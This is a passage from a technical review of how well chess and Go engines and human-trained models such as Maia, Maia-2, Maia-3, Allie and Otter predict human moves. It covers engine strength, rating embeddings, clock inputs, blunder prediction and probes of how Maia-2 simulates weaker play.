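Measuring how much each move lowered the player's chance of winning, compared with a superhuman program's choice, is more informative. Shin, Kim and Kim did this for 1.36 million moves by Korean professionals between 2014 and 2020, using the program's own estimates of the chance of winning. The median loss was 1.68 percentage points. A quarter of the moves lost 0.39 points or less, and another quarter lost more than 4.51.

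By that program's estimates, Leech was right that professionals usually play something worse than the best move. But many of the losses were tiny, and some were probably smaller than the program's errors. The share of moves that lose several points is a better guide to human error than the share that differ from the program's choice. Counting disagreements can also miss improvement. Shin and colleagues found that professional play improved after 2016 even among the moves that still differed from KataGo's choice.

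Another problem, which Leech pointed out in the comments below his post, is that the argument treats the moves in a game as independent. If a professional spends four moves securing a corner that the program would have left alone, the count may record four disagreements even though the two differ over a single decision.

The step from Go to other fields is the weakest, because how often an expert misses the best option depends on how many options there are. A Go player chooses among a hundred or more legal moves, while a doctor choosing between two treatments would pick the better one half the time by tossing a coin. The rate at which expert Go players miss the best move therefore can't serve as a minimum for other fields.

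Go's feedback was also poorer than Leech assumed. A game gives one result after some 200 moves, and that result doesn't show which moves decided it. According to Shin and colleagues, the quality of professional play improved comparatively little between 1950 and 2016, then rose markedly. Shin, Kim and Kim found that Korean professionals improved after October 2017, when free programs began to show them an estimated chance of winning for every alternative, rather than from March 2016, when they could first watch AlphaGo's moves. For decades, despite strong incentives to improve, professionals had kept making mistakes that they had no reliable way to detect. This supports a more modest version of Leech's conclusion, in which experts in other fields may also be far from the best possible decisions where nobody can tell them which of their choices were wrong.

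## Do stronger chess engines predict human moves worse?

So far, stronger chess engines have mostly not predicted human moves worse than weaker ones. In the main study of the question, the strongest version of each engine predicted human moves best. Later measurements suggest that accuracy levels off at high strength, and none shows a clear fall. The only measured drop is among weak versions of Stockfish. But engines of every strength predicted human moves less accurately than models trained on human games did, at least for players within the rating range those models were trained on.

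### Accuracy by strength

In the main study, which introduced the Maia models in 2020, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg ran two engines on their nine Lichess test sets, one for each rating band from 1100 to 1900.

Stockfish chooses moves by alpha-beta search. For each legal move, it considers the opponent's replies, its own answers to those, and so on to a fixed depth. It then scores the resulting positions and picks the move that leaves it best off if both sides play well. In 2020, it scored positions with rules written by human experts. Alpha-beta search saves time by skipping the remaining replies to a move once one reply refutes it. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg varied Stockfish's strength by limiting its depth, from 1 to 15. Leela Chess Zero gets stronger as it trains by self-play, so they used eight versions of widely differing strength.

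The table gives each version's highest accuracy in any rating band. The numbers after Leela are its internal ratings, not Lichess ratings.

| Version | Highest accuracy | Rating band |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 9 | 39.8% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 11 | 40.6% | 1900 |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 |
| Leela 1000 | 26.3% | 1100 |
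| Leela 1600 | 31.4% | 1100 |
| Leela 2200 | 37.1% | 1100 |
| Leela 2700 | 40.2% | 1400 |
| Leela 3200 | 46.0% | 1900 |

Leela's accuracy rose with every step in strength, much as AlphaGo Zero's larger network matched more professional moves than its smaller one. Some of this rise was inevitable, because training starts from a network that moves at random, and a random choice among the roughly 30 legal moves in a typical position matches a person's move only a few per cent of the time. But the last step, from a rating of 2700 to 3200, raised accuracy by 5.8 points, the largest gain in the table, so accuracy had not begun to level off.

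Stockfish's accuracy varied much less. It was lower at depth 5 than at depth 1, recovered by depth 9 and was highest at depth 15. The depth 15 version, which was the strongest, also best predicted players at almost every level, including fairly weak players who play far worse than it does.

Across the nine rating bands, every Maia model, trained on human games, predicted human moves more accurately than every version of both engines. Stockfish at depth 15 matched about 36% of the moves of 1100-rated players, while the Maia model for that band matched just over 50%. The gap began to narrow for players rated above 1900, who were outside Maia's training range.

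The programs did not all search ahead. Stockfish always searches, up to its depth limit. The instructions for *maia-chess*, the code released by Maia's developers at the University of Toronto's CSSLab, limit Maia to evaluating a single position. The paper describes Leela as using Monte Carlo tree search but gives no search settings for the versions it tested. This could matter, because ten passes of search lowered Maia's own accuracy by 5 to 10 points. If Leela did search, Maia's lead might have come partly from not searching and only partly from training on human games.

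### Why Stockfish's accuracy dips and then levels off

In its summary of the study, CSSLab says that very weak Stockfish predicts human moves better than moderately strong Stockfish does, but doesn't explain why. One likely cause is the kind of errors a short search produces.

Suppose Black can trap and win White's bishop in a few moves, and White cannot prevent it. At depth 1, Stockfish's search does not reach the loss, so it plays a natural-looking move, such as bringing out a knight, as many people would. At depth 5, the search reaches the loss, but giving away a pawn with check delays it until after the search ends. Stockfish therefore gives away the pawn, and then loses the bishop anyway. At depth 15, the search goes far enough to show that the check only delays the loss, so Stockfish keeps the pawn. Programmers call the depth-5 error the horizon effect, and few people would make that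 move.

Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it fits another measurement from the same study. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg counted how often each pair of programs chose the same move. The table gives some of the results as percentages.

| | Stockfish 1 | Stockfish 5 | Stockfish 11 | Stockfish 15 | Leela 3200 | Maia 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 1 | – | 48 | 46 | 45 | 47 | 46 |
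| Stockfish 5 | 48 | – | 50 | 47 | 41 | 40 |
| Stockfish 11 | 46 | 50 | – | 69 | 47 | 46 |
| Stockfish 15 | 45 | 47 | 69 | – | 47 | 46 |
| Leela 3200 | 47 | 41 | 47 | 47 | – | 63 |
| Maia 1900 | 46 | 40 | 46 | 46 | 63 | – |

Stockfish at depth 5 agreed with Maia 1900 on only 40% of moves and with the strongest Leela on only 41%, while the other Stockfish versions in the table agreed with them on 46% or 47%. Many of its moves were therefore unusual both for a program that imitates people and for a strong self-taught one, as one would expect if they were mistakes peculiar to a short search. Whatever the cause, this is a case of a stronger engine predicting people worse, since depth 5 plays better than depth 1 but its rate of matching human moves was 3.7 percentage points lower.

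The results at greater search depths matter more for the general question. Between depths 11 and 15, accuracy rose by only half a point, although these versions differ considerably in playing strength. The two versions chose different moves in 31% of positions, and in those positions people must have played the depth-15 choice only slightly more often than the depth-11 choice, because otherwise the two accuracies would be further apart.

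Four more ply of search therefore changed nearly a third of Stockfish's moves and made it stronger, but left its play about as far from human play as before. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg conclude that the way Stockfish gets stronger is largely unrelated to the way people improve. The small rise in accuracy over these depths is evidence against both a simple conflict between prediction and strength and the idea that better play is always more human.

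### Strong engines choose different moves

Strong chess engines often choose different moves from one another, so their accuracy at predicting human moves need not converge as they improve. Stockfish at depths 9 and 11, which are close in strength, chose different moves in 26% of positions. Leela 2700 and Leela 3200 differed in 38%. The strongest Leela and the strongest Stockfish differed in 53%, and that Leela agreed with depth-15 Stockfish no more often than with depth-1 Stockfish.

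The study did not rate the two engines on a common scale, so some of their disagreement may come from a difference in strength. Some may also come from positions with several equally good moves.

The strongest Leela agreed with Maia 1900, a program that imitates people, on 63% of moves, far more than it agreed with any version of Stockfish. This is surprising because Leela had never seen a human game, while Stockfish's rules came from human experts. Chess commentators had already said that Leela's style seemed more human. However, Maia uses Leela's network design, which may have made their choices more similar. If Leela was also running without search, as Maia does, that may have added to the similarity.

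Two engines can predict human moves equally well and still play differently. Leela 2700 and depth-11 Stockfish each matched about 40% of human moves, but they agreed with each other on only 40%. How well an engine predicts human moves seems to depend on both its strength and how it became strong.

### Why a weakened engine does not play like a weak person

Chess websites have long offered weakened engines as practice opponents. Lichess's "Play with the computer" feature, for example, used eight versions of Stockfish with different depth limits. Such an engine can be set to win about as often as a weak player does, but it may not choose the moves that player would.

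Every depth-limited version of Stockfish, including depth 1, matched the moves of stronger players better than those of weaker players. If depth-1 Stockfish played like a beginner, it would have matched 1100-rated players better than 1900-rated ones. CSSLab describes the weakened versions as looking like regular Stockfish with a lot of noise mixed in.

Limiting a chess engine's search depth reduces only how far ahead it looks, so the engine makes different mistakes from a weak human player. Depth-5 Stockfish never overlooks a simple capture within its range, and it evaluates king safety and pawn structure by the same expert rules as the full engine. An 1100-rated player often misses such captures and knows little about pawn structure, but can sometimes follow a forced line well past five ply.

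Adding random moves works no better. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (2026), which uses Stockfish to study cheating in chess, notes that the engine's built-in settings for reduced strength introduce randomness into its choice of move. An invented position shows why random errors are a poor imitation of human ones. Suppose there are 30 legal moves. Half of a group of weak players find the best one, 30% fall for the same tempting mistake, and the remaining 20% spread evenly over the other 28 moves. Compare two programs that also find the best move half the time:

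- The first errs at random, so each of the 29 other moves has a probability of 0.5 / 29, or about 1.7%. It matches a randomly chosen player with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.017, or 26%.
- The second errs as the players do. It matches one with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 28 × (0.2 / 28)², or 34%.

The two programs find the best move equally often and differ only on the tempting mistake. Human errors must contain many such patterns, because the Maia models learned them from recorded games.

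Stopping Leela's training early produces another kind of weak player. Unlike weak Stockfish, the weak versions of Leela matched 1100-rated players best, as a model of weak play should, but their accuracy was too low to be of much use. Leela 1000 matched at most 26.3% of moves, well below depth-1 Stockfish. A half-trained network has not yet learned things that even weak human players know, and it has learned only from games against itself.

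### Measurements since 2020

Tang and colleagues tested both engines again for their Maia-2 paper, using rapid games from December 2019, the same month as the original test sets. Stockfish scored 38.4% at depth 3, 39.4% at depth 9 and 40.4% at depth 15. This matches the earlier rise towards depth 15, but the results don't include depths 1 and 5, so they can't confirm the dip.

Their results for Leela are different. Versions labelled 1500, 2200 and 3200 scored 44.5%, 43.6% and 44.0%, so accuracy hardly changed with strength. In the 2020 study, Leela 1600 never exceeded 31.4%. The two studies used different test games, but that is unlikely to explain a 13-point gap between the weak versions, because the strongest version's scores differed by only about two points. The labels may refer to different networks, or the team may have run Leela with different settings. The paper gives no search settings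 for Leela and does not discuss the discrepancy.

The early part of the 2020 rise must be real, since an untrained network moves at random. But the Maia-2 results cast doubt on how long the rise continues, and more recent networks also suggest a plateau. *UniMaia* (Siu and Istead, 2026) compares a chess model that people can steer with written instructions to five Leela networks running without search. On the published version of the 2020 test data, all five Leela networks scored between 42.9% and 43.5%, while Maia scored 51.4%.

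Neither program looked ahead here, and Maia still led by about eight points, so the lack of search cannot be the main reason for its advantage in the original study. Maia also gave the move that the person played a higher average probability, 39% compared with 32% to 34% for the Leela networks.

The newer networks also predict human moves about as well as the older ones did. *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, a Lichess post by Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues, put Leela's accuracy at around 43%, the same as the five networks in *UniMaia*. Leela has become much stronger since. Monroe and colleagues rated two of its networks without search, and one with the newer transformer design was 278 Elo points above an older convolutional one (2374 against 2096). They also found that the new design added more than 100 points to the full engine.

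The comparison is loose because the Lichess post does not specify which versions its figure covers, and Siu and Istead do not report the playing strengths of their five networks, so we can't tell how accuracy varies with strength among them. Still, if getting stronger had made Leela match human moves less often, the newer networks should have scored noticeably below 43%.

### Stronger players are easier for engines to predict

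Siu and Istead also tested the same networks on other games, including over-the-board (face-to-face) games. The table leaves out the first ten ply of each game. Allie, like Maia, learned from human games.

| Test games | Five Leela networks | Maia | Maia-2 | Allie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lichess, rated 900–1100 | 33.3–33.7% | 45.3% | 44.1% | 48.1% |
| Published 2020 test data | 42.9–43.5% | 51.4% | 53.0% | 57.2% |
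| Over the board, 2020–2024 | 50.1–50.7% | 45.2% | 48.5% | 54.5% |

The engine networks matched about a third of the beginners' moves and half of the moves in over-the-board games, where they predicted more moves correctly than Maia and Maia-2. The most likely reason is that many of the over-the-board players were stronger than those the two models learned to predict. Maia's training stopped below a rating of 2000, and Maia-2 puts everyone above 2000 into a single group. Siu and Istead added 500 points to the over-the-board ratings to make them roughly comparable to Lichess ratings, so even a fairly ordinary tournament player falls outside Maia's range.

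Allie beat the engine networks on all three sets, but its lead over the best of them shrank from 14 points on the first two sets to 4 points on the over-the-board games. The sets also differ in the speed of play and the years they cover, so player strength may not account for all of the change. But the pattern makes sense, because strong players find the best move more often, so a program that looks for the best move will match them more often.

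An engine might therefore predict the moves of the very best players more accurately than any human-trained model. Human-trained models do lose some accuracy on these players. *Matilda* (2026) reports that the largest Maia-3 matched 61.2% of moves by players rated 2500 to 2800 on Lichess and 58.0% by those above 2800. Elite players are rare, so a lack of training games could explain the drop. A fair comparison would require running an engine on the same positions.

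The evidence is weakest for the strongest engines in current use. The *UniMaia* figures are for Leela networks without search, which play far worse than the full engine. The latest published figures for how accurately Stockfish predicts human moves seem to be those in the Maia-2 paper, which stop at depth 15, although the same paper used depth 20 to judge moves reliably. Stockfish has also kept improving, gaining about 46 Elo points between versions 16 and 17 alone. Its accuracy barely changed from depth 11 to depth 15, and there appear to be no published measurements of whether it stays flat, rises or begins to fall in the versions of 2025 and 2026.

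## How do the Maia models predict players of a given rating?

The Maia models train on the games of players at each level, so they learn the moves typical of that level, including some mistakes. The first version, from 2020, used a separate network for each rating band. Later versions use one network that takes the rating as an input. On a shared set of test positions, move-prediction accuracy has risen from 51.6% for the first Maia to 57.1% for Maia-3 in 2026.

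### Nine networks for nine rating bands

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained one network for each of nine Lichess rating bands, each on 12 million games in which both players were in that band. All nine networks share a small six-block design, and each learned to predict the next human move and the winner of the game. A network with 24 blocks was only slightly more accurate.

They then tested every network on players from every band. The table shows where five of the nine did best.

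| Network's training band | Band it predicted best | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1100 | 1200 | 50.8% |
| 1300 | 1400 | 51.8% |
| 1500 | 1700 | 52.2% |
| 1700 | 1800 | 52.7% |
| 1900 | 1900 | 52.9% |

Each network's accuracy fell smoothly on both sides of its peak. The lowest accuracy was 46%, when the network trained on players rated 1900 predicted the moves of players rated 1100. Most networks peaked about one rating band above the one they were trained on, probably because stronger players are easier to predict in general.

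### Why the peaks count against random error

In a simple model of chess skill, every player knows the best move, but weaker players err at random more often. A player chooses the best move with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks any legal move at random, with a larger ε for weaker players. The most likely human move would then be the best move at every level. A network trained on weak players would learn flatter probabilities than one trained on strong players, but its first choice would be the same, so all nine Maia networks would match the moves of any given group of players equally often.

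A more realistic version makes small mistakes more common than large ones. The probability of move a is proportional to exp(Q(a)/T), where Q(a) is the true value of the move and T is larger for weaker players. Raising T brings the probabilities closer together but never changes their order, so the best move is still the most likely at every level, and the nine networks would again tie.

They don't tie. Tang and colleagues later tested three of them on rapid games:

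| Players' rating | Maia 1100 | Maia 1500 | Maia 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| up to 1600 | 51.5% | 50.8% | 48.5% |
| 1600–2000 | 49.1% | 52.6% | 52.3% |
| over 2000 | 45.9% | 50.8% | 53.2% |

The network trained on the weakest players is the best of the three at predicting weak players and the worst at predicting strong ones. If mistakes were random, the three figures in each row would be equal. The most popular move must therefore differ between weak and strong players in many positions.

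These positions are a minority, since the 1100 and 1900 networks chose the same move about 65% of the time in the original tests. The 1100 network was about four percentage points more accurate than the 1900 network at predicting players rated 1100, and that difference must come entirely from the roughly 35% of positions where the two disagreed. In those positions, these players chose the 1100 network's move more often than the 1900 network's by roughly 12 percentage points. So most of what Maia predicts is common to all levels, and rating has a moderate effect on the rest.

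The peaks could reflect weak and strong players' preferences for different sound moves rather than different mistakes. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg sorted the test moves by quality, using Stockfish to estimate how much each one reduced the player's chance of winning. All models were less accurate on worse moves, which is expected if many mistakes are unpredictable. Even on large errors, nearly every Maia network matched more of the moves than any version of Leela. Some mistakes are therefore common enough for a network to predict them as the most likely move.

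### Predicting when a player will blunder

The same team also trained networks to predict whether the next move would be a blunder, defined as a move that lowers the chance of winning by at least 10 percentage points. The training data contained 182 million blunders and 272 million other moves. Half the moves in the test set were blunders, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

The best network scored 67.7% from the board alone and 71.7% with the players' ratings, the time remaining and Stockfish's evaluation added. These networks were specialised for the task and separate from the move-predicting Maia networks, which did far worse when the team tried them on it.

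In a second test, networks predicted whether more than 10% of the players who faced a position had blundered. The test used only positions that more than ten players had faced. The best network was right 76.9% of the time. Predicting a group is probably easier than predicting one player because individual lapses average out.

Blunder prediction is weaker evidence than the peaks that players' errors aren't random. Some positions have many losing moves and others have almost none, so even a player who erred at random would blunder more often in the first kind. A network could learn to recognise those positions and predict blunders that way.

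### Maia-2: one network for all ratings

The first Maia's nine networks differ because they were trained on games by different players and because training involves some chance. As a result, they might predict a good move at 1300, a blunder at 1400 and the good move again at 1500, which is not how people usually improve.

Tang and colleagues addressed this with a single network, Maia-2. They sorted players into 11 rating groups and gave each group a skill embedding, a list of numbers that the network adjusts during training. The network first processes the board without any information about the players. Its attention layers then combine the resulting features, and numbers called queries control how much weight each feature receives. Maia-2 changes the queries according to both players' ratings:

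Q* = Q + (e_a ⊕ e_o) W

Here Q holds the original queries, e_a and e_o are the embeddings of the player to move and the opponent, ⊕ joins the two lists end to end, and W is a table of learned weights. The model can therefore predict different moves for the same board at different ratings. Varying the player's rating changed the predicted move in up to 22% of positions, and varying the opponent's rating changed it in up to 6%.

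Because Maia-2 uses one network for all ratings, it can learn from games between players with unequal ratings, which the first Maia could not use. Maia-2 was trained on 169 million rapid games, with these unequal games over-sampled.

Maia-2's predictions vary more smoothly with rating than those of the original Maia, which used nine separate networks. In 27% of positions, the probability Maia-2 gave to the best move rose at every step up the rating scale, compared with about 1% for the original. This is a more plausible picture of how people improve, but nobody knows the true figure for human players, so it is unclear how smooth the predictions should be.

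Maia-2's gain in accuracy was smaller than the headline result suggests. Maia-2 averaged 53.25% over the three groups in the last table, 1.9 percentage points above Maia 1500, the best single network from the first version and the one Tang and colleagues use for comparison. But Maia 1500 was not meant to predict players of every rating. Using the best of the three Maia networks for each group raises the first version's average from 51.39% to 52.4% and reduces Maia-2's lead to 0.8 points. For players rated up to 1600, the lead is only 0.2 points.

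### Allie: the game as a sequence of moves

Zhang and colleagues built Allie, a program that learns to continue a chess game as a language model learns to continue a text. Its vocabulary is 1,968 possible moves instead of words, and its input is only the moves so far, with no picture of the board. The team started from the weights of GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, and trained the network on 91 million blitz games. The move it ranked first was legal in practically every position from real games.

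Zhang and colleagues trained only two embeddings, a weak one for a rating of 500 and a strong one for 3000, and mixed them for every rating in between. A player rated 1500 gets 60% of the weak embedding and 40% of the strong one. They did this because a separate embedding for each rating would have had too few games to train on and would not have reflected that 1500 and 1505 are nearly the same.

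Allie also predicts how long a person will think and when they will resign. Its predicted thinking times had a correlation of 0.70 with the real ones. It resigned in 86% of the positions where the human player did, and in 0.1% of the others.

Predicting strong players' moves did not make Allie play as well as they do. The team had it play people on Lichess without search, set to each opponent's rating and sampling moves from its predicted probabilities. It performed at 1134 against players rated about 1100, but at 2136 against players rated about 2500. Earlier imitators showed the same shortfall, and adding search to Allie removed most of it.

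### How Maia-3 encodes the board and the rating

In Maia-3, Monroe and colleagues represent a position as 64 tokens, one for each square. Each token records which piece stands on its square now and in the seven preceding positions. In every attention layer, each square receives information from the others. In standard designs, the amount depends partly on distance, which suits text but not chess, where a bishop in one corner can control the opposite corner. Maia-3 instead uses the whole position to compute an adjustment for every pair of squares. It can link a rook to the squares along its row and column, for example, and change those links when the position changes. In a small version of the network, this raised accuracy from 54.7% to 55.4%.

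Maia-3 encodes rating in much the same way as Allie, with anchors at 0 and 5000. For a player rated k, the embedding is

e_k = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

A rating of 1500 gives γ = 0.7, so the network receives 70% of the weak embedding and 30% of the strong one. At 2500, it receives equal parts of each. Almost no one has a rating near either anchor, so the anchors serve only as endpoints for interpolating the embeddings of real ratings. The network attaches both players' embeddings to each of the 64 squares.

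Tang and colleagues gave Maia-2 a separate embedding for each rating range because how people play does not change in proportion to their rating. Maia-3 shows that the input can still vary linearly with rating, since later layers can turn equal steps in rating into unequal changes in play. Monroe and colleagues note that entering the rating as a plain number would be just as expressive. A continuous scale also lets Maia-3 distinguish a player rated 2100 from one rated 2700, whom Maia-2 treats alike.

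Most Lichess games are between middling players, so the team resampled the training games to represent all levels about equally.

### Results on the shared test

The fairest comparison uses the 884,049 blitz positions that Zhang and colleagues collected. They also tested GPT-3.5, a general language model from OpenAI, giving it each game in ordinary chess notation.

| Model | Parameters | Uses earlier moves | Accuracy |
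|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest in rating | 92 million in all | no | 51.6% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | no | 52.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | – | yes | 53.7% |
| Allie, without search | 355 million | yes | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, small | 5 million | yes | 55.4% |
| Maia-3, medium | 23 million | yes | 56.6% |
| Maia-3, large | 79 million | yes | 57.1% |

Maia-2's lead over the first Maia is just 0.4 points here, which fits the corrected comparison above better than the published one. Maia-2 was also at a disadvantage because it was trained on rapid games, while Allie and Maia-3 were trained on blitz games like those in the test.

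All the models that use earlier moves did better than the two that don't, but using earlier moves explains less than half of Maia-3's advantage. When Monroe and colleagues removed those moves from the input, the small Maia-3 still scored 54.0%, two percentage points more than Maia-2, even though it has only about a fifth as many parameters. The rest of the gain must come from the new design, the training games or both.

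Maia-3 improved most on very strong players, where it beat Allie without search by up to five points.

### What position and rating leave out

In theory, a chess player needs only the current position (and a few details, such as whether castling is still allowed) to find the best move. Earlier moves can still help predict what a person will play, because they may reveal a plan or a habit. Monroe and colleagues found that this history improved predictions most for weak players and steadily less for stronger ones. They explain that weak players vary more, so evidence about the individual is more useful.

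*Otter* (Tarun Kumar S, 2026) reports much larger effects. The Otter network has 15 million parameters and receives the last 20 moves and the state of the clock. The table gives its accuracy on 1.1 million positions from rapid games, split equally among 11 rating groups.

| Version of Otter | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Board and ratings only | 47.61% |
| With move history | 52.85% |
| With move history and clock | 55.23% |

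History raised Otter's accuracy by 5.24 points, compared with 1.4 for Maia-3 and about 3 for the first Maia. Otter's weak starting point probably explains much of the difference. Without history, it scored well below Maia-2, which doesn't use history either. Its results in the opening also suggest that the basic version processes the board poorly. Adding history and clock inputs raised accuracy in the first ten ply from 39.5% to 52.1%. These inputs can hold little new information that early, because the position almost fully determines which moves led to it and players have used little of their time. The extra layers that process them were therefore probably making up for a weakness elsewhere in the network.

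Tarun Kumar S concludes that Otter surpasses Maia-2, but took Maia-2's 53.25% accuracy from the Maia-2 paper, which used different test positions. The two-point gap is therefore only a rough estimate of the difference between the models.

Dziwniel and Lu show the effect of the clock more clearly. They trained two versions of a medium-sized Maia-3 design on the same games. One received the time control, both players' remaining time and the pace of the last eight ply, while the other received blanks in their place. The clock data raised accuracy by 0.73 points overall and by 2.45 points when players had less than 5% of their time left. The gain was somewhat larger for strong players, perhaps because they manage their time more systematically.

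The clock mattered more for how serious the mistakes were. Dziwniel and Lu sampled moves from both versions and measured their quality with Stockfish. The version without the clock had learned a single average of calm and hurried play, so it played slightly worse than people with ample time and about 15 centipawns per move better than people in severe time trouble. The version with the clock stayed within a few centipawns of the human level throughout.

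Positions in time trouble differ from other positions, so the team also kept the board fixed and changed only the clock:

| Positions with under 5% of time left | Blunder rate |
|---|---|
| Human players | 11.6% |
| Model with the real clock | 11.4% |
| Model given a false, comfortable clock | 9.0% |
| Model trained without a clock | 9.5% |

The boards were the same in all four rows, so the difference between 11.4% and 9.0% must come from the clock. These results come from one full training run per version, although shorter runs with other random seeds gave similar gains in accuracy.

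They also help to explain why Otter rarely predicts blunders, a weakness that Tarun Kumar S noticed. A model that always predicts the most likely move will predict too few blunders, because even when a player blunders often, any particular blunder is seldom their most likely move. Sampling from the probabilities avoids this, and with the clock as an input, it produced blunders at nearly the human rate.

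In Go, predicting a player's moves also depends on when the game took place. KataGo's *Extra Networks*, a download page for the Go program's neural networks, describes a network from July 2024 trained to predict human moves across all ranks and many periods. The announcement, *KataGo v1.15.x*, explains that users can set the rank of player to imitate, or choose professional play from any year back to 1800. The year should be a useful input because professionals changed their openings so much after 2016. The network can also be used to estimate rank from moves. KataGo's release notes show a board that labels each possible move with the average rank of the players expected to choose it, which a teaching tool could use to pick out the mistakes worth reviewing.

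### How Maia-2 simulates a weaker player

A network set to a low rating might play badly because it fails to represent important facts about the position, or because it represents them but chooses a bad move anyway. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested both explanations on Maia-2, using more than a million positions in which the model blunders at low rating settings and plays the best move at higher ones.

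Researchers studying Maia-2 listed 172 facts that a program can check directly on the board, such as whether a piece is under threat. For each fact, they trained a linear probe, a simple formula that estimates the fact from the network's internal numbers. The probes were right about 96% of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed between the lowest and highest rating settings. So when Maia-2 at a low setting leaves a knight to be captured, its internal numbers usually still encode the threat.

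Maia-2's design makes this result less surprising. The network receives the rating only after its first part has processed the board, so a low rating can't prevent that part from detecting a threat. A low rating could still have caused later layers to erase that information, but the probes worked just as well on the final layers.

Jiao and colleagues then froze the whole network except its output layer, which turns the internal numbers into move probabilities and holds 8.2% of the parameters. They retrained that layer to choose the best move, with a separate version for each of 71 facts. On new positions of the same kind, accuracy at the lowest ratings rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. Even when they trained the layer only at the highest rating setting, its accuracy at the lowest setting was 80.0%. Maia-2 therefore already had the information needed for the better move when it was simulating a weak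 player, in nearly the same form as when it was simulating a strong one.

In a further test, the team amplified internal features associated with the relevant fact, without changing any weights. This raised accuracy at the lowest ratings to 42.7%, whereas amplifying random features raised it only to 16.3%.

These figures don't mean that Maia-2 contains a strong chess engine. It already found the best move in these positions at its highest setting, and the 172 facts concern the current board, not plans several moves long. The retrained layers were also specialised, since a layer trained on one kind of threat mostly did worse than the original on positions involving other facts.

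Some information does seem to fade at low ratings. In earlier probes of Maia-2, Tang and colleagues found that Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position was easier to read from the network at high rating settings than at low ones. Both findings could be right if a low setting preserves facts such as whether a knight is attacked but weakens the network's judgement of who stands better.

### One architecture for both goals

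Monroe and colleagues also used Chessformer, the design behind Maia-3, for a strong engine. They put a Chessformer network of 191 million parameters into Leela and played this version against one with an older convolutional network of about the same size. Over 2,000 games at each of three time limits, the Chessformer version was stronger by 105 to 112 Elo points. Versions of Leela with Chessformer networks also beat Stockfish to win three online computer tournaments.

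Monroe and colleagues conclude from this that human compatibility and performance "need not be opposing goals". Their evidence is good for the architecture. The adjustments for pairs of squares added 0.7 points of accuracy in small networks that predict people's moves and 83 Elo points in small networks that play to win, because a design that suits the geometry of chess makes almost anything about the game easier to learn.

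But the two networks share only a design. Maia-3 learned from human games to predict the move the person played, while the Leela network learned from self-play games to predict the distribution of moves that the search had explored. They have separate weights and produce different outputs for the same position. The paper reports human-move accuracy only for Maia-3 and playing strength only for the Leela network, so it doesn't show whether either improved at the other's task.

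When most players at some level fall into the same trap, a network that outputs only one move can't both predict those players and choose the best move. A better architecture can't change that, although a rating input lets one network give different answers for different players. The experiments on Maia-2 come closer to combining the two goals than the Chessformer results do, because both the typical mistake and the best move could be read from the same internal numbers in Maia-2. But Jiao and colleagues needed a different output layer to get the best move, and each new layer worked well only on its own kind of position.

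## Why do the best move and the likeliest human move differ?

A program that always found the best move would choose different moves from people in many positions. People make mistakes, and some mistakes are more popular than the best move. When two moves are equally good, the program may pick the less popular one. People tend to play familiar moves out of habit or convention, whether or not those moves are best. Real engines make mistakes too.

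Only some of these causes force a program to choose between predicting people and winning. It has to choose when most people make the same mistake, but when two moves are equally good, it can play the more popular one without hurting its chances of winning.

### Sorting the disagreements

In the notation used earlier, a program's expected accuracy is the average probability that people play its chosen move, f(s):

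A(f) = E[p(f(s)|s)]

A perfect imitator reaches the accuracy ceiling, and any other program falls short of it by

E[max_a p(a|s) − p(f(s)|s)]

Each position adds its own amount to this shortfall, which makes it possible to split the total by cause. Take ten invented positions:

| Positions | What people play | Imitator's accuracy | Perfect player's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | the best move, 70% | 70% | 70% |
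| 2 | two equally good moves, 60% and 30% | 60% | 45% |
| 2 | a mistake, 50%; the best move, 20% | 50% | 20% |
| All 10 | | 64% | 55% |

In the second row, the perfect player picks one of the two good moves at random, so it matches people (60 + 30) / 2 = 45% of the time. The ties lower its overall match rate by 2 × (0.60 − 0.45) / 10, or three points, and the popular mistakes lower it by 2 × (0.50 − 0.20) / 10, or six points, for a total gap of nine points.

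The perfect player misses 45% of the moves and the imitator misses 36%, so most of the perfect player's misses would remain even if it were designed only to predict human moves.

If the people improve so that 50% find the best move and 20% make the mistake in the last two positions, the perfect player's accuracy rises to 61%, while an imitator that has learned the new habits still scores 64%. The remaining three-point gap comes entirely from ties. Half the people still go wrong in those two positions, but their errors no longer put the perfect player behind the imitator there. Human error creates a conflict only where one mistake is more popular than the best move.

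Habit and convention have no row of their own because they can produce either kind of gap. They can make one of two equal moves twice as popular as the other, or keep a mistake popular for decades. In *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, Beheim (2025) describes a Go move that grew popular in the late 1980s and early 1990s and had a respectable win rate. In 1996 Go Seigen, one of the strongest players of the 20th century, called it poor, and it vanished from professional play. Beheim also cites earlier evidence that players choose opening moves partly for their popularity, even after controlling for how well the moves perform and each player's past preferences.

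### Engine mistakes can raise or lower accuracy

No engine plays perfectly. *A Chess Firewall at Zero* (2016) notes that chess engines often change which move they rank first during a search, and that their choice becomes more stable as the search deepens. An engine that stops early may therefore choose a move that it would have ranked lower after a longer search.

Suppose an engine errs in one of the six easy positions by playing a move that only 5% of people choose. Its accuracy at predicting human moves falls by (0.70 − 0.05) / 10, or 6.5 points. If it instead plays the popular mistake in one of the last two positions, its accuracy rises by three points. Correcting either error would make the engine stronger, but correcting the first would improve its predictions of human moves, while correcting the second would make them worse.

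Whether accuracy rises or falls as an engine gets stronger therefore depends on which mistakes it stops making. At first, it mostly stops making mistakes that hardly any person would make. Later, it may improve more by avoiding traps that people fall into. This would fit the Stockfish and Leela measurements, in which accuracy rises early and then levels off. It would also allow accuracy to fall at higher strength, though nobody has clearly observed this yet.

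### The softmax model of choice

The usual mathematical model of imperfect choice is the softmax, the model of graded random error that the Maia results contradicted. Writing β for 1/T gives each player a sensitivity to value that grows with skill:

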